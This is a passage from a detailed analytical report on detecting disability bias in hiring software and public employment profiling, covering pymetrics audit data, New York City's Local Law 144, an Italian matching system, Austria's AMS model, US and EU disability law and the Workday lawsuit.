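About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers expect they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race and could not test positions where too few applicants reported it. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, as with undisclosed disabilities.

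### People rejected everywhere

Half a million people in the records applied to more than one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 42% and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figure. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% (only about 20 people) were rejected by all of them.

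The same applicant can be rejected repeatedly through pymetrics' software, partly because the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. In addition, 42 of its models screened applicants at more than one company, so an applicant rejected at one company was certain to be rejected at any other that used the same model. Repeated rejection through a single vendor's software is also at issue in the lawsuit against Workday, another hiring-software company.

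To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. Since nobody applies for every job, a simulation used only models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed each person. In it, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

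The researchers suggest that this pattern may be distinctive to centralised screening, because they did not find it in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used invented applicants who were about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail repeatedly. Real applicants differ in ability, and even separate, accurate assessments would reject some of them repeatedly. The stored results and shared models show that the vendor's design links rejections across employers, but the records cannot separate that effect from differences between applicants.

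### What carries over to disability

The percentages for race do not indicate the size or even the direction of any disability gap. In the résumé experiment by Wang and colleagues, language models favoured women and Black candidates on average but penalised disabled candidates.

The lesson about pooling applies to disability too, because it follows from arithmetic. The study also suggests that debiasing is hard even for race, on which the vendor had data. A vendor with no disability labels cannot train a model to equalise selection rates for disabled applicants, and equalising rates by race would not remove a time limit that hurts people with low vision.

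Storing game results is a risk for disabled applicants. If someone with multiple sclerosis plays during a relapse, or without an adjustment she needs, the same poor results could be used in every application she makes for most of a year. Without disability labels, nobody can tell from the records how often this happens, if at all.

Testing each position separately would be difficult for disability. In the contractor survey by DCI Consulting, a US firm that advises employers on compliance, 2.5% of applicants disclosed a disability. At that rate, an average pymetrics position would have about 60 applicants who disclosed one. If the software recommended 58% of everyone else, it would meet both conditions for adverse impact only if it recommended 27 or fewer of the 60. If the 60 were split into four disability categories of 15 people each, it would have to recommend four or fewer from a category,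 compared with about nine at the 58% rate. Many positions have fewer applicants than average, too few even for these tests.

### New York City's audit law

Most employers will not give researchers this kind of access, so some governments have considered making audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require them for hiring software. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

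In its final rule, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, requires auditors to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The most selected category is the reference group. For tools that score candidates, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

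New York City's AI hiring law does not require disability figures, and it mentions disabled candidates only indirectly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must tell candidates that they can request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. Candidates who request either may be missing from the audit.

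The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might be violating others.

The median is a poor cut-off for employers that advance only a few applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a small group averages a fifth of a standard deviation below everyone else. With the cut-off at the median, the group's impact ratio is about 0.84. If the employer advances only the top 5%, the ratio is about 0.65, but the published audit would still show 0.84.

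### Few audits and little enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, a study of the law's early effects, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers may still have complied with the law, because the city counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough say to put its software outside this definition, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

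In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

About 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group being examined, a deliberately extreme assumption. When they instead spread those applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. A few audits did not use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator.

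The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of enforcement was just as critical of the city. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including those to route complaints better, train staff, and hold interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate.

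The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It also reports that algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. These changes do not add disability to the required ratios, so even full enforcement would produce no disability figures.

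### Published audits leave disability out

Published audits that give selection rates for disabled applicants are hard to find and may not exist. Gerchick and colleagues report that nearly all of the 116 audits in their study covered only the categories the law requires, and they recommend that future laws add disability, pregnancy and age.

The audit of pymetrics can be compared with the independent study. BABL AI reviewed tests that pymetrics had run on its own data for 2022 (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2023). The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.915, for Black applicants, and the lowest for any combination of race and sex was 0.871, for Asian women. BABL AI's overall verdict was "PASS", but it listed disability status among nine characteristics for which nobody had measured disparate impact, and stated that it was not certifying the model as free of bias.

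The audit pooled results from many positions, which the city's rule allows. Its pooled ratio for Black applicants is almost the same as the independent study's, although the two are not directly comparable because the study covers a longer period and a wider set of employers. An employer that read only the audit would not have learned that some positions failed badly.

The audit also left out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and sex, about 31% of the total. Applicants could report both on a voluntary screen after the last game. A disability question on that screen would miss anyone who quit before finishing the games.

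Like the federal Uniform Guidelines, the law exempts small groups. Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people that is. BABL AI gave no ratio for 1,376 Native American applicants, although a sample that size is enough to estimate a selection rate to within about three percentage points. The exemption would probably cover most disability categories.

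Other vendors' audits have similar limits. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), posted by the drug company Pfizer, uses data on applicants to several employers nationwide. Gerchick and colleagues found what seem to be the same results in audits posted by Pfizer, the airline JetBlue and two other companies. A disabled applicant to one of these companies therefore learns very little from the audit about how that company uses the software. An audit of an AI interviewer sold by Eightfold AI uses criteria written for the New York law, and those criteria do not require a check of how the software rates people who stutter.

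US law restricts what employers may ask about disability before a job offer, which gives auditors a reason to leave it out. But vendors are better placed than anyone else to measure it. If 2.5% of the roughly 450,000 applicants in the pymetrics audit had disclosed a disability, that would have been about 11,000 people. Four equal categories would have about 2,800 people each, enough to detect a gap of three percentage points. Very few employers could reach these numbers alone. A Mantel-Haenszel test could then compare these applicants with others who applied to the same positions.

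### What records add to experiments, and the problem of cause

Software that assesses applicants through games is hard to audit with test applicants, because researchers cannot easily create two identical people the way they can write two identical résumés. Records of real applicants can be used to audit this software. They also show which jobs people apply for, how often they encounter the same vendor's software, and how many of them a biased model affects.

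The audit results do not show why a gap between groups exists. Applicants from different groups may differ in skills relevant to the job. The employer may have chosen unrepresentative staff as examples for the model, or a game may measure something the job does not need. The pymetrics researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of the models' accuracy, and could not see how managers used the recommendations. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

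Suppose a vendor's records showed that its games recommended 40% of applicants with low vision and 58% of everyone else. Small text or a time limit might cause the gap, or the games might measure a visual skill that the job requires. The vendor could test this by giving a random half of all applicants a version with larger text and no time limit, while still granting adjustments to anyone who asked. If the gap were much smaller in that half, the original design would be at least partly the cause.

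A cheaper first step would be to retrain the model without the speed measures and rescore past applicants. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so any change in the recommendations would come from the retraining. The comparison would show how much the speed measures contributed to the gap, but not how the applicants would have played if they could have read the screen.

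## Public employment services that match or profile job seekers

Many public employment services already record job seekers' health conditions, so they should find it easier than private employers to monitor disability gaps. They use matching systems to propose employers or vacancies to candidates. They also use profiling systems to predict each job seeker's chance of finding work, and use the prediction to decide what help to offer. Italian researchers have built a matching system for disabled candidates, and Austria has tested a profiling system that uses health impairment as an input.

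### An Italian system that promises alerts

Kuznetsov and colleagues designed the Italian system with staff at the public employment centre in Villafranca di Verona, in the Veneto region. According to their 2025 paper, the system tracks the success rate of matches by disability category, education level and region. It uses statistical tests to check for bias before it affects real placements, and automatically alerts administrators when a bias metric passes an acceptable threshold.

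The researchers name no statistical test and give no alert threshold, minimum group size or false-alarm rate. They don't define a successful match or report results for any disability category. They write that the software matches people robustly whatever their disability, but the chart they offer as support compares prediction models, not groups of candidates.

In a follow-up, *Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching*, Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2026) extend the system to five simulated employment centres. They acknowledge "the absence of formal group-based fairness audits" and list comparisons by disability type, severity, sex, age and region as future work. Trials at partner centres were only starting, so no published results show what the alerts catch or miss.

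The data would not have allowed a meaningful audit anyway. Kuznetsov and colleagues paired 1,000 candidate records with 500 company records, which they describe as authentic in one place and synthetic in another. Nobody knew which of the 500,000 pairs would have led to a job, so they generated the outcomes with a formula that scored each pair on compatibility (40%), attitude (30%), distance (20%) and the company (10%). Pairs scoring above 0.6 could become "matches", with a probability that rose with the score. They concede that this is circular, because their models partly learn to recover the formula.

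The researchers also simulated the candidates' disability types, making 20% of candidates physically disabled and 15% psychiatrically disabled, for example. Disability type is not in the formula. If they assigned it independently of attitude and the other ingredients, the simulated outcomes would be about equal across categories and would pass a fairness test because the simulation contained no discrimination. Education is a partial exception because the researchers gave people with intellectual disabilities lower education levels for realism, which makes it hard to separate education from disability type in these data.

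### What goes into a match score

The system that staff use has its own weights, which employment specialists helped to choose: 35% for compatibility, 25% for distance, 20% for attitude and 15% for the company. Kuznetsov and colleagues do not explain the remaining 5%. If the gap is a mistake, it lowers every score alike and hardly matters for fairness. If it reflects a fifth factor, that factor needs checking like the other four.

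The software assesses compatibility by comparing a list of the kinds of work a candidate should not do with a description of the company. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. This probably works best for physical limits, since a company description is more likely to mention ladders or heavy loads than conflict with customers or shifts that change at short notice. The software could therefore steer people with physical disabilities away from jobs they could do with the right equipment, while sending people with psychiatric disabilities to jobs they cannot keep. Both groups might still get the same number of recommendations.

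The distance is a straight line on the map. In Veneto, which has mountains and a lagoon, this can be a poor guide to the journey, especially for someone who cannot drive.

Attitude is a score from 0.3 to 1.0 for readiness to work, so it can change the final score by up to 14 points out of 100. The papers do not describe how the attitude score is assigned. If counsellors assign it in interviews, they may mistake a depressed person's flat voice or an autistic person's lack of eye contact for low motivation.

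The company score is higher for employers with a good record on disability inclusion. That seems sensible for an individual match, but it lowers the scores of everyone who lives where few such employers exist. Regional gaps would be hard to interpret even without this effect. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite ministry figures that put the employment rate of disabled people at 5.7% in Bolzano and 1.2% in Sicily, so an alert based on placement rates would go off for Sicily whatever the software did.

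Staff can also set a minimum attitude score, a minimum compatibility score and a maximum distance of 5 to 50 kilometres. If one centre sets a higher minimum attitude score than its neighbour, this could produce a regional gap even if both use the same model. A monitor needs a log of these settings to tell whether a gap comes from the settings or the model.

### Nearly every pair gets a recommendation

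The published test results suggest that the software recommends almost every pair of candidate and company, though neither paper reports the share of pairs recommended. The best model, LightGBM, recommends 99.89% of the true matches (recall 0.9989), and about 82% of its recommendations are true matches (precision 0.8207). It classifies 82.86% of all pairs correctly (accuracy 0.8286).

These three numbers determine the base rate, here the share of pairs that are true matches. Call it b:

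correct recommendations = 0.9989b

all recommendations = 0.9989b / 0.8207 = 1.217b

errors = 0.218b wrong recommendations + 0.001b missed matches = 0.219b

The error rate is 1 − 0.8286, or 0.171, so b is about 0.78. The model therefore recommends 95% of all pairs (1.217 × 0.78), including 78% of the non-matches.

Kuznetsov and colleagues report a very different base rate, 17%. With that base rate and the same precision and recall, accuracy would be about 96%, not 83%. The results for the other six models also imply a base rate of 78%, as does the growth of the training set from 400,000 pairs to 625,208 when the team applied SMOTE. This technique adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome, typically until both outcomes are equally common. If it did so here, the more common outcome accounted for half of the 625,208 pairs, which is 78% of the original 400,000.

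The reported F1 score of 0.90, an average of precision and recall, is less informative when most pairs are matches. If 78% of pairs are matches, a program that recommended every pair would score 0.88. If only 17% of real pairs are suitable and the software still recommended 78% of the unsuitable ones, about four in five of its recommendations would be wrong.

With selection rates near 95%, most gaps would barely lower the impact ratio. If candidates with psychiatric disabilities were in 15% of pairs and the software rejected them twice as often as everyone else, the ratio would still be 0.95.

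The order of the recommendations matters more, because counsellors see a ranked list, and the model is much weaker at ordering. Given one true match and one non-match, it scores the true match higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each candidate gets their own list of companies and is not ranked against other candidates, so measuring candidates' ranking exposure would not reveal a gap between disability categories either. A monitor could instead compare, across categories, how far away the first ten employers on each list are, how many have a suitable vacancy, and how many invite the candidate to an interview.

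Counting pairs instead makes significance tests too sensitive, because each candidate appears in 500 pairs. With 150 candidates in the sensory category and 200 in the physical one, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant in a z-test that treated all 175,000 pairs as independent. An administrator would get alerts about trivial differences in selection rates, while the rankings would go unchecked.

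### Austria's forecast of job prospects

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced its profiling system in 2018. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written by the consultants who built the system, describes the method. The model's short-term forecast is the probability that a job seeker will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and its long-term forecast is the probability of at least 180 days within two years.

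Job seekers with a short-term chance above 66% go into a high group, and those with a long-term chance below 25% go into a low group. Everyone else goes into a middle group. The model has 96 versions, for different forecasts, populations and lengths of unemployment.

Holl and colleagues published one short-term version as an example. It is a logistic regression, so each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a total, which a formula then converts into a probability. The baseline case is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, a service job and a steady work record, who lives in a region with a favourable labour market.

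| Change from the starting point | Total | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 52% |
| Completed apprenticeship (+0.28) | 0.38 | 59% |
| Health impairment (−0.67) | −0.57 | 36% |
| Weak regional labour market (−0.83) | −0.73 | 33% |
| Health impairment and weak regional labour market | −1.40 | 20% |

In this version, a health impairment roughly halves the odds of finding work, and living in one of the weaker regions lowers them even more. Upper secondary or university education adds only 0.01, far less than an apprenticeship.

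The AMS model records health impairment only as yes or no, so a blind programmer and a builder with a bad back get the same deduction. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the AMS left soft skills out of the model because they were too hard to measure, yet reduced health to a single variable. Monitoring based only on the model's inputs could compare people with and without an impairment, but not people in different disability categories.

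### Accurate for whom?

AMS defended the model in a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019). It wrote that at least 80% of people in the high group reach the short-term target and that at most 15% of people in the low group reach the long-term one. It also wrote that it had chosen the cut-offs of 66% and 25% to achieve this accuracy, so the figures partly reflect that choice.

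Allhutter and colleagues found precision figures of between 80% and 91% in the documentation, including separate ones for women, men and a few provinces. They list none for people with health impairments and none for the middle group. Precision also leaves out the people whom the model should have put in a group but did not. An invented example with 1,000 people of each kind shows why that matters:

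| | Health impairment | No health impairment |
|---|---|---|
| High, middle and low group | 100, 500, 400 | 350, 550, 100 |
| Low group: reach the long-term target anyway | 60 of 400 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Everyone who reaches the long-term target | 400 | 750 |
| Share of these whom the model put in the low group | 15% | 2% |

The low-group forecast is right for 85% of people, both with and without an impairment. But among those who do find enough work, the model wrongly placed 15% of people with an impairment in the low group, compared with 2% of the others. The agency could calculate the last row from its own records, at least for past cases.

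Outside researchers have begun similar work. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on data about young job seekers, after criticism that it treated people unequally by gender and citizenship. The economic research institute WIFO (2022) reconstructed the three groups for unemployed people from 2014 to 2017. Researchers could use the same approach to calculate error rates by health impairment.

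### The dispute over the Austrian model

The agency mainly argues that the model describes the labour market as it is. People with health problems do find work less often, so a forecast that ignored this would be less accurate. In its letter, the AMS adds that counsellors are meant to question each forecast, discuss it with the client and correct it if necessary. It also argues that the software should be compared with counsellors' unaided judgement. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the agency claims that counsellors were more pessimistic than the software. If that also holds for disabled clients, scrapping the software could leave them worse off.

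Critics reply that the model treats employers' behaviour as a characteristic of the job seeker. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law lets the agency collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but the model uses none. If employers in a district reject applicants with epilepsy, this shows up only as a lower forecast for people with impairments. Clients who then get less training find work less often, and the next version of the model is trained on those results.

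Austria's Ombudsman Board raised the related objection that if forecasts of poor prospects keep coming true, the agency's support has not improved those people's prospects. High accuracy for the low-prospects group may therefore be a sign of failure, and a programme that helped its members would lower the model's measured accuracy. This is a good reason not to judge a profiling system by accuracy alone.

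The health ministry presented the model as a tool that only suggests a group. Its leaflet, BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), promised that an outside research institute would observe the launch and report regularly. *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) argued that the lower scores for women and disabled people were very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law. According to an update to that article, Austria's data protection authority declared the system illegal in August 2020 and said its deployment should be suspended. The decision was open to appeal and, because it came from a data protection regulator, did not settle whether the model discriminated against disabled people.

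### When a low score brings more help

The usual interpretation of an impact ratio depends on selection being good for the person selected. That is usually true of a shortlist, but in a profiling system it depends on what the service does with each group the system sorts people into.

Under the AMS plan, clients in the high group would get little counselling and no long training courses, because the agency expected courses to prolong their unemployment. If the young man from the example had one earlier spell of unemployment, which adds 0.65, his predicted chance would be 68%, putting him in the high group. (Such spells raise the forecast, perhaps because many seasonal workers return to their old employers.) If he also had a health impairment, his predicted chance would be 52%. He would then be in the middle group and get more support, as long as his long-term chance was at least 25%.

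A lower score has a less certain effect on someone already in the middle group. According to the AMS letter, people in the low group could choose outside support centres that offer at least twice as much counselling, and some wage subsidies would rise as prospects fell. Money reserved for disabled people would stay reserved. But an AMS information sheet says that sending low-group clients to outside providers would free its own staff for the middle group. Allhutter and colleagues conclude that the low group would get less support, since the agency considered expensive programmes poor value for this group. Both accounts can be right, because a client may see a counsellor more often and still lose the chance of a skilled-worker course.

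In the invented example, the impact ratio for people with health impairments therefore depends on which group counts as "selected":

| Group counted as selected | Impact ratio | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.29 | Much worse forecasts, but also fewer people denied long courses |
| Middle | 0.91 | Nearly equal access to the main training budget |
| Low | 4.00 | Much more counselling, or much more exclusion from training |

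A four-fifths alert on the high group would trigger, and the easiest way to clear it would be to raise the forecasts of people with impairments. Some of them would then lose courses they need. An alert on the middle group would not trigger, even though 40% of people with impairments were in the low group.

Job seekers do not always welcome more help. The AMS letter discusses whether to offer people subsidised jobs in social enterprises when nobody expects these to lead to regular work. A job seeker who refuses such an offer risks a sanction. One of Austria's ombudsmen wanted people to have a free choice, but the AMS replied that the law did not allow it. A monitor that counted every such offer as a benefit would therefore count offers that people could not freely refuse as good treatment.

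Recommendations in the Italian system are closer to a benefit, but a recommendation for an unsuitable job can waste a candidate's time or end in a failed placement. In both countries, a monitor would do better to record what people receive after they are scored: hours of counselling, training places, subsidies, interviews, refusals and sanctions. It could then compare people with similar needs across disability categories. Deciding whose needs are similar is as difficult as deciding who is qualified. The forecast is a poor measure of need, because someone with a 20% chance of finding work may gain a lot from a course or nothing at all.

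### Finding out whether the help works

A randomised trial can show whether a service's recommendations benefit people. Switzerland's migration authority ran one to test an algorithm that recommends where to settle refugees, and staff carried out the randomised recommendations as part of their daily work. The algorithm improved refugees' employment, according to *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026). The trial matched refugees with places to live, so it is little evidence of how well an algorithm would match disabled people with employers. But a disability service could use the same design, for instance by giving the software's recommendations to a random half of its counsellors' clients and the usual service to the other half.

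The Italian team projects that its software would raise the placement rate from 35% to 45%. A trial would need about 750 candidates, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The team classes a centre with 500 active candidates as medium-sized, so two such centres could run the trial together. Testing whether each disability category benefits would take far more people. If 15% of candidates have sensory disabilities, as in the simulated data, the trial would need about 5,000 participants to detect the same improvement among them. For language and communication disorders, which make up 5%, it would need about 15,000.

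## Disability law, complaints and applicants' accounts

Statistical tests can require hundreds of people in a disability category, but disability law protects individual applicants. In the United States, an employer can break the law by wrongly rejecting a single disabled person, even if it selects disabled and non-disabled applicants at equal rates. Several recent complaints concern events that monitoring selection rates would not record, such as a refusal to caption a video interview.

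### When one rejection is unlawful

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers employment agencies and employers with at least 15 employees. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) describes three common ways hiring software can lead to a violation. The employer may refuse an accommodation that an applicant needs to get an accurate score. The software may screen out someone who could do the job. Or the employer may use the software to seek health information before making a conditional job offer.

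An applicant who alleges a screen-out must show that one of the employer's criteria excludes, or is likely to exclude, a disabled person or a class of disabled people. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. Statistics can help prove a claim about a class, but an individual can make a claim without them.

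The EEOC gives the example of an employer that requires a score of 90% on a memory game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 400 non-disabled applicants and 20 of 40 disabled applicants pass, which gives an impact ratio of 1. One of the disabled applicants who failed is blind and could not see the game. If she could do the job, her rejection may well be unlawful. Adding five points to every disabled applicant's score would raise the group's selection rate without helping her.

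A large gap can also be lawful. A bus company that requires its drivers to have good eyesight will reject a much higher share of applicants with low vision than of other applicants, and it can defend the requirement if safe driving depends on it.

Evidence that a test predicts job performance does not rule out disability discrimination. The EEOC gives the example of an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scores badly on a test of ignoring distractions. The score may correctly predict trouble in a noisy office, but she might do well with a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer may have to provide. The test's scores can therefore be calibrated for people with psychiatric disabilities as a group and still underestimate how well she would work with those accommodations.

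The rule on health questions applies regardless of outcomes. An employer can violate it by giving applicants a test before a job offer that could identify their medical conditions, even if everyone passes and even if the person who complains has no disability.

Requests for accommodation are easy to miss because an applicant does not have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". Telling the software vendor that a medical condition makes the test difficult counts as a request. If the vendor ignores the request, the employer is probably responsible, even if nobody told the employer about the problem. The EEOC recommends training staff to handle requests from people who ask for a different test format after receiving a poor score.

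The Department of Justice advises employers to examine hiring technology before and regularly during use, which supports continuous monitoring. It tells them to check whether the technology screens out people who could do the job, with accommodation if needed. This can happen even when disabled and non-disabled applicants are selected at equal rates.

The EEOC has since deleted the 2022 AI guidance that it had cited in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, keeps a copy online, and the Justice Department still had its own guidance on its website in mid-2026. Neither document had the force of law. Both explain duties in the ADA and its regulations, so deleting one did not remove any duty.

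Anyone who waits for statistical proof of discrimination may miss the legal deadline for filing a charge. An applicant must file with the EEOC within 180 days of the alleged violation, or 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. In the earlier example of a graded alert, the strictest level took about 15 months to trigger. By then, people whom the service rejected in the first five months would have missed even the 300-day deadline.

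### Disparate impact since 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, is unconstitutional. The opinion applies this conclusion to the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In the department's view, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*).

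The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The argument is also hard to extend to disability. Congress wrote the ban on criteria that screen out disabled people into the ADA itself, and the Constitution restricts decisions based on race much more strictly than decisions based on disability. The ADA requires employers to accommodate disabled people and does not let non-disabled people sue over that different treatment. An employer that changes a test because it excludes blind applicants therefore runs little of the legal risk that the memo describes.

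The EEOC now seems unlikely to bring a case based only on a gap in selection rates, so disabled applicants whose only evidence is statistical will probably have to rely on private lawsuits and state agencies. Bloomberg Government reports that the memo also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If employers stop collecting and analysing selection data for race and sex, disability monitoring that uses the same records could end too.

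### State and European duties

Several US states have passed or tightened rules on hiring software, and the EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk.

| Law | Dates | Main rules for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since 1 October 2025 | No discriminatory use; accommodations where needed; four years of records |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to applicants |
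| Connecticut SB 5 | Liability rule since 1 October 2026; fuller disclosure from 1 October 2027 | Using software is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed 14 May 2026; due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions, human review |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for hiring from 2 December 2027 | Bias checks, accessibility, human oversight, monitoring |

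None of these laws sets a metric or an alert threshold for disability, so an employer must decide what gap to look for and how much evidence should trigger a response. A court or agency may later disagree.

California's regulations come closest to describing how monitoring affects liability. Under them, anti-bias testing is relevant to a discrimination claim, as are how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. The regulations also cover software that may disadvantage people with certain disabilities, for example by measuring reaction time, and the employer may have to offer an alternative.

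According to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when it evaluates a claim, but testing does not guarantee protection. This is sensible for disability, since a vendor could run a flawless test for racial bias without ever checking whether its video interview has captions.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before the law's main duties took effect. Mills still describes the state's standard as "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the central duty of the 2024 law. The replacement relies more on telling applicants about the software and letting them contest its decisions. For someone with a rare disability, a human review is probably more useful than annual reports of group averages, if the reviewer can order a different test.

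The EU duties were due to start in August 2026, but this year's amendment postponed them. When they apply, vendors will have to examine their data for possible bias and make high-risk systems accessible to disabled people. Employers will have to monitor the systems they use and tell candidates about them. Public bodies, including public employment services, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The EU has banned software that infers people's emotions at work since February 2025, and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment.

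Older EU equality law requires reasonable accommodation and prohibits neutral criteria that would put people with "a particular disability" at a disadvantage without justification. In *VL v Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that treating one group of disabled workers worse than other disabled workers can be discrimination. A placement service whose clients are all disabled therefore cannot answer a complaint from candidates with psychiatric disabilities by saying that it has no non-disabled clients to favour.

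### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the first proposed class action to challenge AI screening software broadly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, relaying Reuters). The court has let disparate-impact claims proceed, including one under the ADA, but has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

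Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, bases her ADA claim on asthma and a history of cancer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim but allowed an amended one in June 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the amended claim alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. The judge has not decided whether Workday's software does this.

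Workday says the claims are false. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions. It also said it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

The plaintiffs cannot see Workday's bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's public statement that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a law firm's account of the ruling, recommends that other companies also put lawyers in charge of such tests. If they do, companies may monitor more, but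 outsiders will learn less from it. A company that later wants credit for its tests under California's rules would presumably have to disclose them.

In the same ruling, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Workday must produce certain workforce reports about its own hiring, because it uses the same tools. Some of these reports went to OFCCP and may include the disability figures that federal contractors had to collect until September 2026.

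In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It argues that the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It also argues that the three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and work only when a customer switches them on. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

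Workday also asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. According to Workday, the data exchanged before trial do not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. A statistical case for the disability class will probably be harder to build, because few application files contain anything that hints at disability as usefully as a graduation date hints at age.

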